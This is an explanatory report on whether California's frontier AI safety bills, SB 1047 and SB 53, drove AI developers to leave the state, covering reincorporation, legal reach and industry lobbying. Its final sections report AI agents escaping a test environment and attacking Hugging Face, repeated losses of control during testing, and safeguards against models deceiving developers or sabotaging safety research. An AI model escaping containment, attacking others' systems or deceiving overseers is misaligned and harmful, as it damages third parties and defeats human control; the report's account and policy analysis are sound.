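# Threats to leave California over AI safety bills, and companies reincorporating outside Delaware

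## What does it mean for an AI company to leave a state?

Since 2024 the California legislature has passed two bills on the safety of the most capable AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower successor, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Opponents warned that such laws would drive developers out of the state, and in 2025 the press reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California during a dispute over the company's corporate restructuring. Over the same years, Tesla, Dropbox and several other large companies moved their incorporation from Delaware, where American corporations customarily incorporate, to Texas or Nevada, a trend journalists called "DExit".

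People use "leaving" a state to mean either reincorporating elsewhere or moving operations out. Tesla left Delaware through votes and filings, and had no factory there to close. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) that left California altogether would have to move its researchers and give up its customers there. California has a good deal at stake, since the Governor of California (2025) counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state in June 2025.

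### Five things that can move

A company has at least five locations, and it can change any of them while the other four stay where they are.

| What moves | Law and taxes that go with it | Main cost of moving it |
|---|---|---|
| State of incorporation | Corporate law; annual franchise tax | Lawyers, and votes of the board and shareholders |
| Headquarters | Exposure to lawsuits of every kind; some local business taxes | Offices, and relocation of executives |
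| Research staff | Employment law; payroll and personal income tax | Relocation pay, and the loss of people who refuse to go |
| Data centres | Property tax; building, power and environmental rules | New construction or new rental contracts |
| Product market | Consumer, product and AI safety law; much of state corporate income tax | The revenue from customers in the state |

A company's state of incorporation is the state under whose corporate law it exists, and the company needs no office or employee there. Changing it, which lawyers call reincorporation or redomiciling, usually takes a legal conversion. *Is “DExit” real?*, by Hoggatt, Litowitz and colleagues, advises companies that both the board and the shareholders must approve. The yearly bill may fall afterwards. According to *DEXIT*, a guide by the law firm Husch Blackwell, Delaware charges its corporations an annual franchise tax,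 Nevada has none, and Texas applies its own only from $2.47 million of annual revenue. These taxes are small for a company that spends $100 million on one training run.

When a company moves its headquarters, its main executive office changes, but nearly all other employees can stay where they are. The main legal effect is on where the company can be sued. A corporation is normally "at home" in its state of incorporation and in the state of its headquarters, and anyone may sue it there on any claim. Courts in other states mostly hear claims that arise from its dealings in their state.

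Research staff are harder to move. They have homes and families, and those in the San Francisco area can also go to rival employers nearby, so a developer that orders its researchers to Texas should expect to lose some of them. Existing data centres stay where they are, but a developer can rent the next one in another state or build it there at great expense, and researchers in San Francisco can run training jobs on it remotely. A developer that stops selling in California loses whatever customers there would have paid, and the Governor of California calls the state's economy the fourth-largest in the world.

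Charity supervision does not fit neatly into any of the five. It applies only to developers with a nonprofit in their structure. The state attorney general has powers over those developers' charitable assets, and these powers came to matter for OpenAI.

### The internal affairs doctrine

American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to relations among a company's directors, officers and shareholders. Under this rule, called the internal affairs doctrine, directors owe the same duties no matter which states the shareholders live in. If a San Francisco company is incorporated in Delaware and a shareholder in Ohio thinks its board agreed to an unfair merger price, the shareholder sues under Delaware law. The case most likely goes to the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes without a jury.

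Where a company incorporates can matter a lot to the people inside it. Under Nevada's 2025 amendments, as Hoggatt and colleagues describe them, directors and officers are liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law, which is more protection than Delaware or Texas gives. Texas lets a corporation require shareholders to hold a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, to bring a derivative suit (a suit on the company's behalf).

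The internal affairs doctrine covers only a company's internal governance, so it doesn't apply to an engineer's wage claim or a state's AI safety statute. California therefore regulates a Delaware corporation in San Francisco much as it would regulate one chartered in California, and reincorporating from Delaware to Nevada doesn't change that.

### Whom the two bills covered

SB 1047 applied to developers of a "covered model". AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), from an online archive of AI legislation, covers a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations (elementary calculations) and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill also applied to a company that fine-tuned (further trained) someone else's covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency was to reset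 the computing thresholds.

The bill also put duties on operators of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

Nothing in these definitions depends on location. A developer was any "person" who performed the training, and a person could be an individual, a company or any other nongovernmental body. The AGORA text does mention California when it defines critical infrastructure by the effects its loss would have "in the state", and it makes the state attorney general responsible for receiving safety documents and for enforcement. Under one clause, a court was to disregard the corporate forms of affiliated companies and hold them jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged themselves to avoid liability and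 the arrangement would frustrate recovery.

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and drops the cost test. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who has trained or begun to train a model that meets this threshold is a "frontier developer", and the count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenues. Because the statute counts affiliates and revenue from everywhere, a company would not get below the revenue threshold by selling less in California or splitting in two. An earlier version set that threshold at $100 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the legislature's analysis of the bill.

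A developer's obligations depend on its size. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and none may retaliate against safety staff who raise concerns. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) notes that most of the obligations apply only to large developers. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A large developer that fails to meet these requirements faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

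SB 53 does not specify what ties a developer to California. Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models*, another law firm's note, observes that the law is not expressly limited to developers based in the state. It expects California to apply the law to companies that sell AI products there, as the state does with other laws when a business has sufficient contacts with it. An older California statute on training data is more explicit, applying when a developer makes a system "publicly available to Californians", in the words of the official digest to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The lawmakers who wrote SB 53 did not borrow that wording for the new law. The view that SB 53 covers companies with Californian customers is therefore an inference from how states usually enforce their laws, though it looks like a safe one.

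It is still disputed whether the Constitution lets a state regulate conduct beyond its borders at all. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that some state proposals on model development burden interstate commerce more than their local benefits justify, and that states should instead regulate harmful uses within their borders. Recent court decisions have been more favorable to the states. *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality*, an article in the Texas Law Review, concludes that two Supreme Court decisions removed some of the earlier restraints. One of those decisions concerned a California law about meat from humanely kept animals. In *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025), a case about casino owners, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let the state attach conditions about out-of-state investments to a licence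 to do business in California.

The thresholds may change. The California Department of Technology's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the first official review of SB 53's definitions, is due by January 1, 2027. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents broader recommendations from November 2026, including baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training as well as after release, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. If these become law, developers will have more to gain from being beyond California's reach.

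### One developer, five moves

An imaginary San Francisco company has a Delaware charter, $2 billion in annual revenue and one model, which took more than 10^26 operations and $300 million to train. Under SB 53, it is a large frontier developer. If SB 1047 had become law, the model would have been a covered model. A violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the training run's computing cost, or about $30 million, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. The company tries regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing a location for its lighter rules, and starts with the cheapest move.

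An AI company that moves its incorporation from Delaware to Nevada no longer owes Delaware franchise tax and is no longer subject to Delaware fiduciary law. A shareholder who believes the directors ignored a safety problem must then overcome Nevada's protections against director liability. The company's duties to California do not change. It must still publish its safety framework and report incidents, because SB 53 does not mention a developer's state of incorporation.

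If an AI company moves its headquarters to Austin but keeps its laboratory in San Francisco, California is no longer its "home" for purposes of litigation, so anyone suing it there needs a claim with some link to the state. Executives who actually move stop paying California income tax on what they earn in Texas, which doesn't tax wages. The company's California income tax hardly changes, because the state generally uses sales to customers in California to calculate how much of a company's income it can tax. SB 53 still applies to the company, and California employment law still covers employees who work in San Francisco.

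Moving the researchers has more effect. California employment law generally protects people who work in California, and the state keeps adding to it. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes one addition, SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. A company that moves its laboratory to Austin is largely free of such rules. The move also makes it uncertain whether SB 53's whistleblower protections apply, because they are in the state's Labor Code. On their face they cover any employee responsible for critical safety risks, and the AGORA text requires notice to remote workers without specifying where they work, but a court might hesitate to enforce them for an employee in a Texas office. SB 53's requirements for a framework, transparency reports and incident reports still apply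 after the move, because they are in the state's business code.

The fourth move, training the next model in a Texas data centre, changes almost nothing about a company's obligations under SB 53. Operations count toward the statute's 10^26 threshold wherever the chips are, and the statute places no duties on whoever runs the machines. The company avoids California's power prices and building permits, which may be a good reason to go but is unrelated to AI safety law.

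The first four moves leave the core of SB 53 in place. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, made roughly this point in 2024 when he replied that moving away would not avoid SB 1047. Only the fifth move, closing the service to Californians, seriously weakens the state's authority over the company. California's product laws would no longer apply to the company's future conduct, including the companion chatbot rules that, according to WilmerHale, now require independent child safety audits and let an injured child or a parent sue. SB 53 has no exemption for a company that has left. But if the company had no office, staff or customers in California, the "sufficient contacts" that Baker Botts refers to would be hard to show, and the attorney general would struggle to bring a case. Even then, the exit may be incomplete if another firm builds the model into a product and sells it in California.

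A developer that dislikes a product rule can contest it, which is cheaper than leaving the state. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block a California law on disclosing training data. The court refused, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports the state's argument for upholding that decision on appeal.

### Threats and predictions

This report also calls a warning about departure a threat if the speaker says their own company will or may leave, and a prediction if the speaker says other companies, founders or engineers will leave. For example, "We will move our headquarters to Austin if the governor signs" is a threat. "Founders will start their companies in Austin" is a prediction, even if the speaker invests in start-ups and wants the bill to fail.

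Threats to leave and predictions that companies will leave call for different evidence. A chief executive can carry out a threat, but also has an obvious reason to make one while legislators are still amending a bill, whether or not the company has started planning a move. The test of a threat is what the company does next. A prediction is harder to check because it requires counting many firms and estimating how many would have left without the law.

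## What did opponents of SB 1047 say companies would do?

Between June and August 2024, venture investors, trade groups, members of Congress and OpenAI warned that SB 1047 would push AI work out of California. Governor Newsom had expressed some of the same concern in May, when he told a San Francisco audience, "I don't want to cede this space to other states or other countries" (GZERO Media, 2024).

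Opponents who warned of departures predicted that engineers, founders or companies in general would leave California. No developer wrote that it would move its own headquarters, laboratory or charter if the bill became law. Most of those who predicted departures did not explain how leaving would free anyone from the bill.

### Investors and founders

Anjney Midha (2024), then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made the boldest prediction, telling the firm's podcast in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that most start-ups "will simply have to relocate to more AI-friendly states or countries". He expected them to move their whole operations. He argued that small companies could not afford the lawyers to work out which costs counted toward the bill's $100 million test, and that no rational founder would risk jail over what someone else did with a model. He did not name a start-up that planned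 to leave, or one that was close to spending $100 million on a model.

Two days later, Y Combinator, the start-up incubator that backed Airbnb and Dropbox, sent its own letter, signed by more than 140 AI founders. Gardiner and Korte (2024), in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*, quoted the letter's warning that the bill "could gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent". In that passage, the founders wrote about the state's talent and AI companies in general, not their own companies' plans. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports their reasoning that developers might move out of California because companies elsewhere would escape the bill's thresholds.

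In August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 threatened to be "another government decision that pushes tech companies out of California", and cited Apple, HP and Tesla as precedents (a16z, 2024). Apple had announced a campus for 3,000 employees in North Carolina but kept its headquarters in California. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which is the company Ramaswamy's source is about, moved its headquarters to Houston to save costs and recruit talent, according to the headline in his footnote. Tesla moved its headquarters to Austin. California had no frontier AI safety law when the companies made these decisions, so none of them was responding to one.

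Ramaswamy also noted that San Francisco and San Jose had lost tech jobs between 2022 and 2023, but that figure covers the whole tech industry, not just AI. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) counts more than 4,200 Californian AI start-ups that had raised $159 billion since 2020. The association's president, Bobby Franklin, cited these numbers to show what the state could lose. They also show that investors put large sums into Californian AI companies during what a16z described as a flight from California.

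Franklin predicted that compliance costs would "encourage developers to relocate to other states or nations". He added that California depends so heavily on capital gains taxes that "even a slight migration" of AI start-ups could hurt its budget. A handful of successful companies can indeed produce a large share of those gains, but the state would lose most of the tax revenue only if founders and employees lived elsewhere when they sold their shares.

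The technology industry group Chamber of Progress said on its web page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the bill was "encouraging tech companies to flee the state" and take their tax revenue with them. The group singled out a clause requiring developers to certify their safety work under penalty of perjury, calling it "a surefire way to force developers to flee California". Wiener then removed criminal liability from the bill in mid-August, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*, so the group's most specific reason for expecting departures no longer applied.

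Chamber of Progress was also one of eight groups behind R Street Institute's August 27 letter, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). The coalition wrote that the bill would "chill investment and innovation" and lead to stagnation, but did not predict that anyone would leave California.

### Lofgren and OpenAI

Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose wrote to Wiener on August 7 as the senior Democrat on the House science committee. She saw a real risk that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She called this "not entirely speculative", citing Meta's recent decision not to release its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe.

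Other opponents repeated Lofgren's sentence or relied on her letter. An August 15 letter to Newsom contained nearly the same words. House Science Committee Democrats list its eight signatories, all from California's delegation and including Lofgren. OpenAI quoted her on August 21, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* cites her letter. On whether companies would leave, all three add little to her sentence and its European example. In *Lies and deception*, a critical commentary on the campaign against the bill, Lovely similarly complains that OpenAI offered few arguments of its own and relied on the politicians' opposition.

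Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, predicted in a letter to Wiener that SB 1047 would drive "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs" out of California to look for better prospects (OpenAI, 2024). He introduced OpenAI as a San Francisco company and did not suggest that it would move. He spent most of the letter arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI.

It's hard to see why engineers would have left. The bill put its safety duties on the companies that employed them, and its whistleblower protections (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) would if anything have strengthened their position in California. Engineers would have had a reason to go if their employers moved, or if laboratories in other states grew faster and hired more, but Kwon described neither possibility. It is more plausible that entrepreneurs would have left, because they choose where to start a company.

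A Bloomberg report comes closer to a threat. According to one anonymous person who knew OpenAI's property plans, the company had put conversations about expanding its San Francisco offices on hold because of uncertainty about regulation in California. Even if the account is accurate, pausing talks about expansion is far from planning to leave the city. The report also appeared while the bill was awaiting a vote in the Assembly, when such a story would have been useful to OpenAI, whether or not anyone there meant it to come out.

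Wiener responded to OpenAI in a press release, pointing out that the company had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", as PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reports. OpenAI later changed its position on state regulation and called for stronger rules in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

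### Would leaving have avoided the bill?

Lofgren's sentence combines incorporating elsewhere, which is a legal filing, with giving up the California market. Neither would have exempted a San Francisco laboratory from SB 1047.

Incorporating elsewhere would not have exempted a company from the bill, which put its duties on whoever trained a covered model. San Francisco start-ups usually have Delaware charters, so most of the companies Lofgren was worried about had already incorporated outside California. She may have meant that founders would base their offices and staff elsewhere too. That would be a much bigger step than incorporation, and its effect would depend on how far the bill reached beyond California.

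Withholding a model from California also would not have freed a San Francisco laboratory from the bill, because the laboratory would still have trained the model there and the bill's duties began before training. Ramaswamy complained that the bill targeted developers "even if they never commercialize or sell their AI model publicly". The attorney general could have asked a court for an order against such a developer before any harm occurred. Meta's decision in Europe is therefore a poor precedent, since Meta kept a product out of a distant market while it carried on working in California. A Californian developer that withheld its model at home would have lost local customers and still had the same legal duties.

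Wiener had already written on July 1, in a public reply to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, that SB 1047 would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, just as the state's privacy law does. To avoid the bill, a developer would have to stop doing business in what was then the world's fifth-largest economy. He told Lofgren the same thing on August 11. He also argued that people had predicted an exodus before the privacy law, and that others had said Miami and Austin would replace San Francisco, which then recovered.

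However, the phrase "doing business in California" was Wiener's and did not appear in the bill's coverage rules. Ramaswamy wrote that nothing in the bill required a developer to have any dealings with the state, and that courts presume a state's laws do not apply outside its borders. He concluded that developers could "avoid its burdens by moving out of state".

Both men were too confident. Wiener treated as settled a question that the text left to the courts. Ramaswamy was right about the gap, but his conclusion doesn't follow for a company that trains in Texas and sells in California, because selling there is conduct inside the state. He also argued in the same letter that the bill interfered unlawfully with commerce between states, which is an odd objection to a law that companies could escape by moving out of state, though lawyers often and legitimately make alternative arguments like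 these. A developer considering a move to Austin in 2024 could not have been sure that it would avoid the law. The safe option was to move the laboratory and also stop serving Californians, and none of the opponents predicted that companies would do both.

Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, made Wiener's case again in August. Gandhi replied to the House Democrats in *Setting the Record Straight* that abandoning the California market was not "a sensible business calculation", because he expected compliance to cost little. He quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies Silicon Valley, as saying that the region's ecosystem would not disappear over "reasonable regulation that carries a small burden of compliance". Opponents did not think the burden was small, so her remark answers them only if she was right about the cost.

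### Harm without anyone moving

Opponents' argument that new companies and investment could go elsewhere was better than their argument that existing companies would leave. A law can shrink a state's industry this way even if every company already there stays, and a list of departures wouldn't show the loss.

A founder who hasn't yet hired anyone can easily pick Austin over San Francisco. Wiener answered that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, not start-ups. Ramaswamy replied that even young AI companies routinely spend more than $100 million on training, but his evidence was that many had raised that much. The bill's threshold applied to the cost of training each model, and a company that raises $100 million can spread it over several models.

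His argument about growth in computing was stronger. He cited an estimate that the amount used to train AI models was increasing by a factor of 4.1 each year. At that pace, a developer whose current model took 3 × 10^25 operations would pass the bill's main threshold of 10^26 in about ten months. The cost test would still have exempted companies that trained cheaply, but an ambitious founder planning several years ahead could reasonably have expected the bill to apply eventually.

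Existing companies can also expand elsewhere. Apple did this in North Carolina, and OpenAI's paused office talks might have led to the same result, if Bloomberg's source was right. A company that does this keeps its California headquarters and most of its California staff, but the state misses out on jobs it would otherwise have gained. Meta warned of something similar, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, writing that the bill threatened to make the state unfavorable to AI development and deployment.

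The most serious concern was about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. Once a developer publishes such a model, it cannot take the model back or see what people do with it. If the law can hold the developer partly responsible when someone removes the safeguards and causes a disaster, the cautious choice is to stop publishing, and Lofgren predicted that developers would. Small companies, universities and students who build on free models would then lose access to new ones.

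Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made a similar argument in a Fortune commentary, which the California Chamber of Commerce summarized. She expected the bill to do the most harm to the public sector, universities and small companies. Researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a statement that also warned the bill would discourage open releases. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, asked for a veto for similar reasons.

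Gandhi's answer addresses part of this. The bill required developers to be able to shut down only the models they still controlled, and anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model took over responsibility for its safety. But removing safeguards can cost far less than that, and the original developer might then still have had to show that it had taken reasonable care. It is fair to consider this a drawback of the bill.

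If Meta stopped publishing its models, start-ups in Austin and San Francisco would both lose them, and neither could get them back by moving. The concern about open models was therefore a weak reason to expect companies to leave California, though it was a good argument against SB 1047. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody could observe any of these effects under it.

### Developers who did not join the warnings

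Anthropic, another San Francisco developer, would have had to comply with the bill and at first did not support it. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) sent the Assembly's appropriations committee a list of changes it wanted, including removing the perjury language and a proposed new state agency. It mentioned that it employed hundreds of people in California, as well as people in other states, Canada and Britain, but it did not link this to the bill or use it to threaten to leave.

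The legislature adopted some of the changes. On August 21, the same day as Kwon's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. Anthropic thought companies like itself could manage the burden and wrote that its early concerns about innovation had been "greatly reduced". It still disliked several provisions, including the attorney general's power to go to court before any harm had occurred. In 2025, Amodei told KQED that he had thought the bill's central idea was good but had feared that its tests would be too rigid.

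So two frontier developers in the same city, facing the same duties, came to opposite conclusions on the same day. This makes it harder to believe that the bill would have made frontier development in California unworkable. It doesn't prove that compliance would have been cheap, because Anthropic already had a safety policy much like the one the bill required and had just won several of the amendments it asked for.

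Amodei also discussed relocation on the podcast *Econ 102*. According to Video Highlight's summary of the episode, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on AI's Moat, Risk, and SB 1047*, he did not think companies' threats to leave California were genuine and regarded them as a negotiating tactic. He was speaking about competitors, which is a reason for some caution. The public letters contain only predictions, so either he had heard threats in private or he was treating the predictions as threats.

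Elon Musk of xAI said California should "probably" pass the bill. He had already moved Tesla's headquarters to Texas, a move Ramaswamy had cited as evidence that regulation drives companies away.

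## What did developers do when SB 53 became law?

Newsom's veto left the predictions about SB 1047 untested. On September 29, 2025, he signed SB 53, which has applied to frontier developers since January 2026. No developer appears to have left California because of it, and in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to make the law stricter.

### The warnings of 2025

Opponents of SB 53 said less about companies leaving than opponents of SB 1047 had, and they said it more mildly.

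On August 11, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state rules if the developer had signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI or had a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and had committed to letting a federal centre evaluate its models, so it would have had little more to do under its own proposal.

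Lehane mentioned departures once, when he urged the state to protect smaller developers from challenges such as "a liability regime that pushes them out of California". He was warning about other companies, and he named neither them nor SB 53. His warning doesn't apply well to the signed law, because SB 53 covers only developers that train the largest models and, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* from Senator Scott Wiener's office, creates no new liability for harms caused by AI. OpenAI was in a dispute over its restructuring that summer, but Lehane did not suggest in the letter that it might leave California.

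He also warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". CEQA is a 1970 law that requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, and opponents can sue over the quality of the study. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) blamed CEQA for making it "dramatically harder to build housing" in California, because people had not understood the law's broader effects. OpenAI feared that a modest-looking AI law would likewise become a serious obstacle and that California would fall behind other states.

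The history of CEQA is a fair reason to worry about disclosure laws, but SB 53 works differently. A builder can't start until the CEQA review is finished, and a neighbour's lawsuit can hold up the project for years. SB 53 doesn't require anyone's approval before a developer trains or releases a model, and the attorney general enforces its penalties.

Three trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. They did not warn that companies would leave in the long passages of their joint letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation. They also objected that the bill spared small developers, citing DeepSeek, a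 Chinese company, as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model. Lehane had asked the state to do the opposite and exempt small developers from rules that larger companies could bear more easily.

The closest thing to a warning that companies would leave came from a journalist, Albergotti (2025), in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, a column for the news site Semafor. He described "a game of chicken" and asked how far lawmakers could go before "the state's biggest source of tax revenue begins to flee". He called SB 53 more modest than SB 1047 and wrote that AI companies opposed it as a first step down a slippery slope. His question was therefore mostly about laws that California might pass later, and companies' conduct under SB 53 can't be used to answer it.

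Anthropic endorsed the bill. In the letter that the committee reprinted, the company said it would prefer a federal law but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It wrote that SB 53 would formalize practices many frontier developers, including Anthropic, already followed, and that without such a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the bill, since a company that already publishes its safety policies gains when its rivals have to do the same. It was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters and opponents. The listed opponents were all trade and business groups, through which large technology companies often lobby.

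### What a move could save

SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Each developer has to describe how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it secures the weights (trained parameters) of unreleased models. It also has to explain how it uses outside assessors and how it handles the risks of models that its own staff use. The law sets no minimum standard for these practices. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

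The other paperwork is lighter. Most large developers already publish a "system card" when they release a model, and a developer can use it to meet the requirement for a transparency report. Large developers send the state confidential summaries of internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They may black out trade secrets in what they publish.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The whistleblower protections don't cover contractors, but a large developer must give its safety staff a way to raise concerns anonymously within the company.

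The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, about the minimum for a large developer. Fines for several violations would add up, and a public finding that a company had broken its own safety promises might hurt it more than the fine.

To escape SB 53, a developer would probably have to stop serving Californians as well as move its laboratory, as the first section explained. Even then, it would face similar rules elsewhere. New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The version of New York's bill that the legislature passed in 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, much less than California allows.

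According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, and signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Lehane himself wrote that the code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California".

Developers send their European documents privately to the regulator, as Wiener's office pointed out, while California requires less detail but makes them publish it. A developer that moved to Austin and gave up its Californian customers would still have to write a safety framework if it sold in Europe. It would avoid publishing the framework, some reports to the state and the risk of a fine, but these are small benefits compared with the loss of the whole Californian market.

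### Frameworks and the first complaint

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and OpenAI followed with a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, according to the AI website TensorFeed. Each company kept its older safety policy as a separate, voluntary document. It is less clear which other frontier developers have written a document specifically for SB 53, and the law doesn't require a new one if an existing policy covers the required subjects.

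A company that keeps two documents can put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy, which it can revise whenever it likes, and limit the other to what the law requires.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with the release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework called for special safeguards at that risk level, for example to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

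OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It also had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, read the same documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

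The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, so the dispute doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law. It shows how developers can respond to SB 53 without moving. A company can rewrite an inconvenient promise, publish the change and explain why. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, similarly described the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

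The state would also have trouble catching a developer that quietly ignored its plan. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticizes the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance and says enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that outsiders have done little to check whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because no standard external audit exists. This is a weakness in a safety law, but it also gives companies one less reason to leave California.

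### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General's Office later filed. OpenAI said it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar escapes.

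SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. The state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The definitions help explain why. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but property damage must exceed $1 billion to qualify. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and a developer could easily dispute whether the deception clause applies.

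OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on August 21 OpenAI became the first major developer to publicly ask California to strengthen the law. It wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, such as conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. OpenAI said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

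A year earlier, Lehane had asked the state to accept European and federal commitments in place of its own rules. OpenAI had its own reasons for changing position. It had just suffered an embarrassing failure and could expect the legislature to act regardless of what the company said, so it made sense to propose a narrow definition before someone else proposed a broad one. New rules would also bind its competitors. Still, a company preparing to get away from California's AI laws would have little reason to ask for more of them.

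Despite the request, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the state was monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law.

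On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleged that the company had misled the public about its safeguards and had answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the Hugging Face hack.

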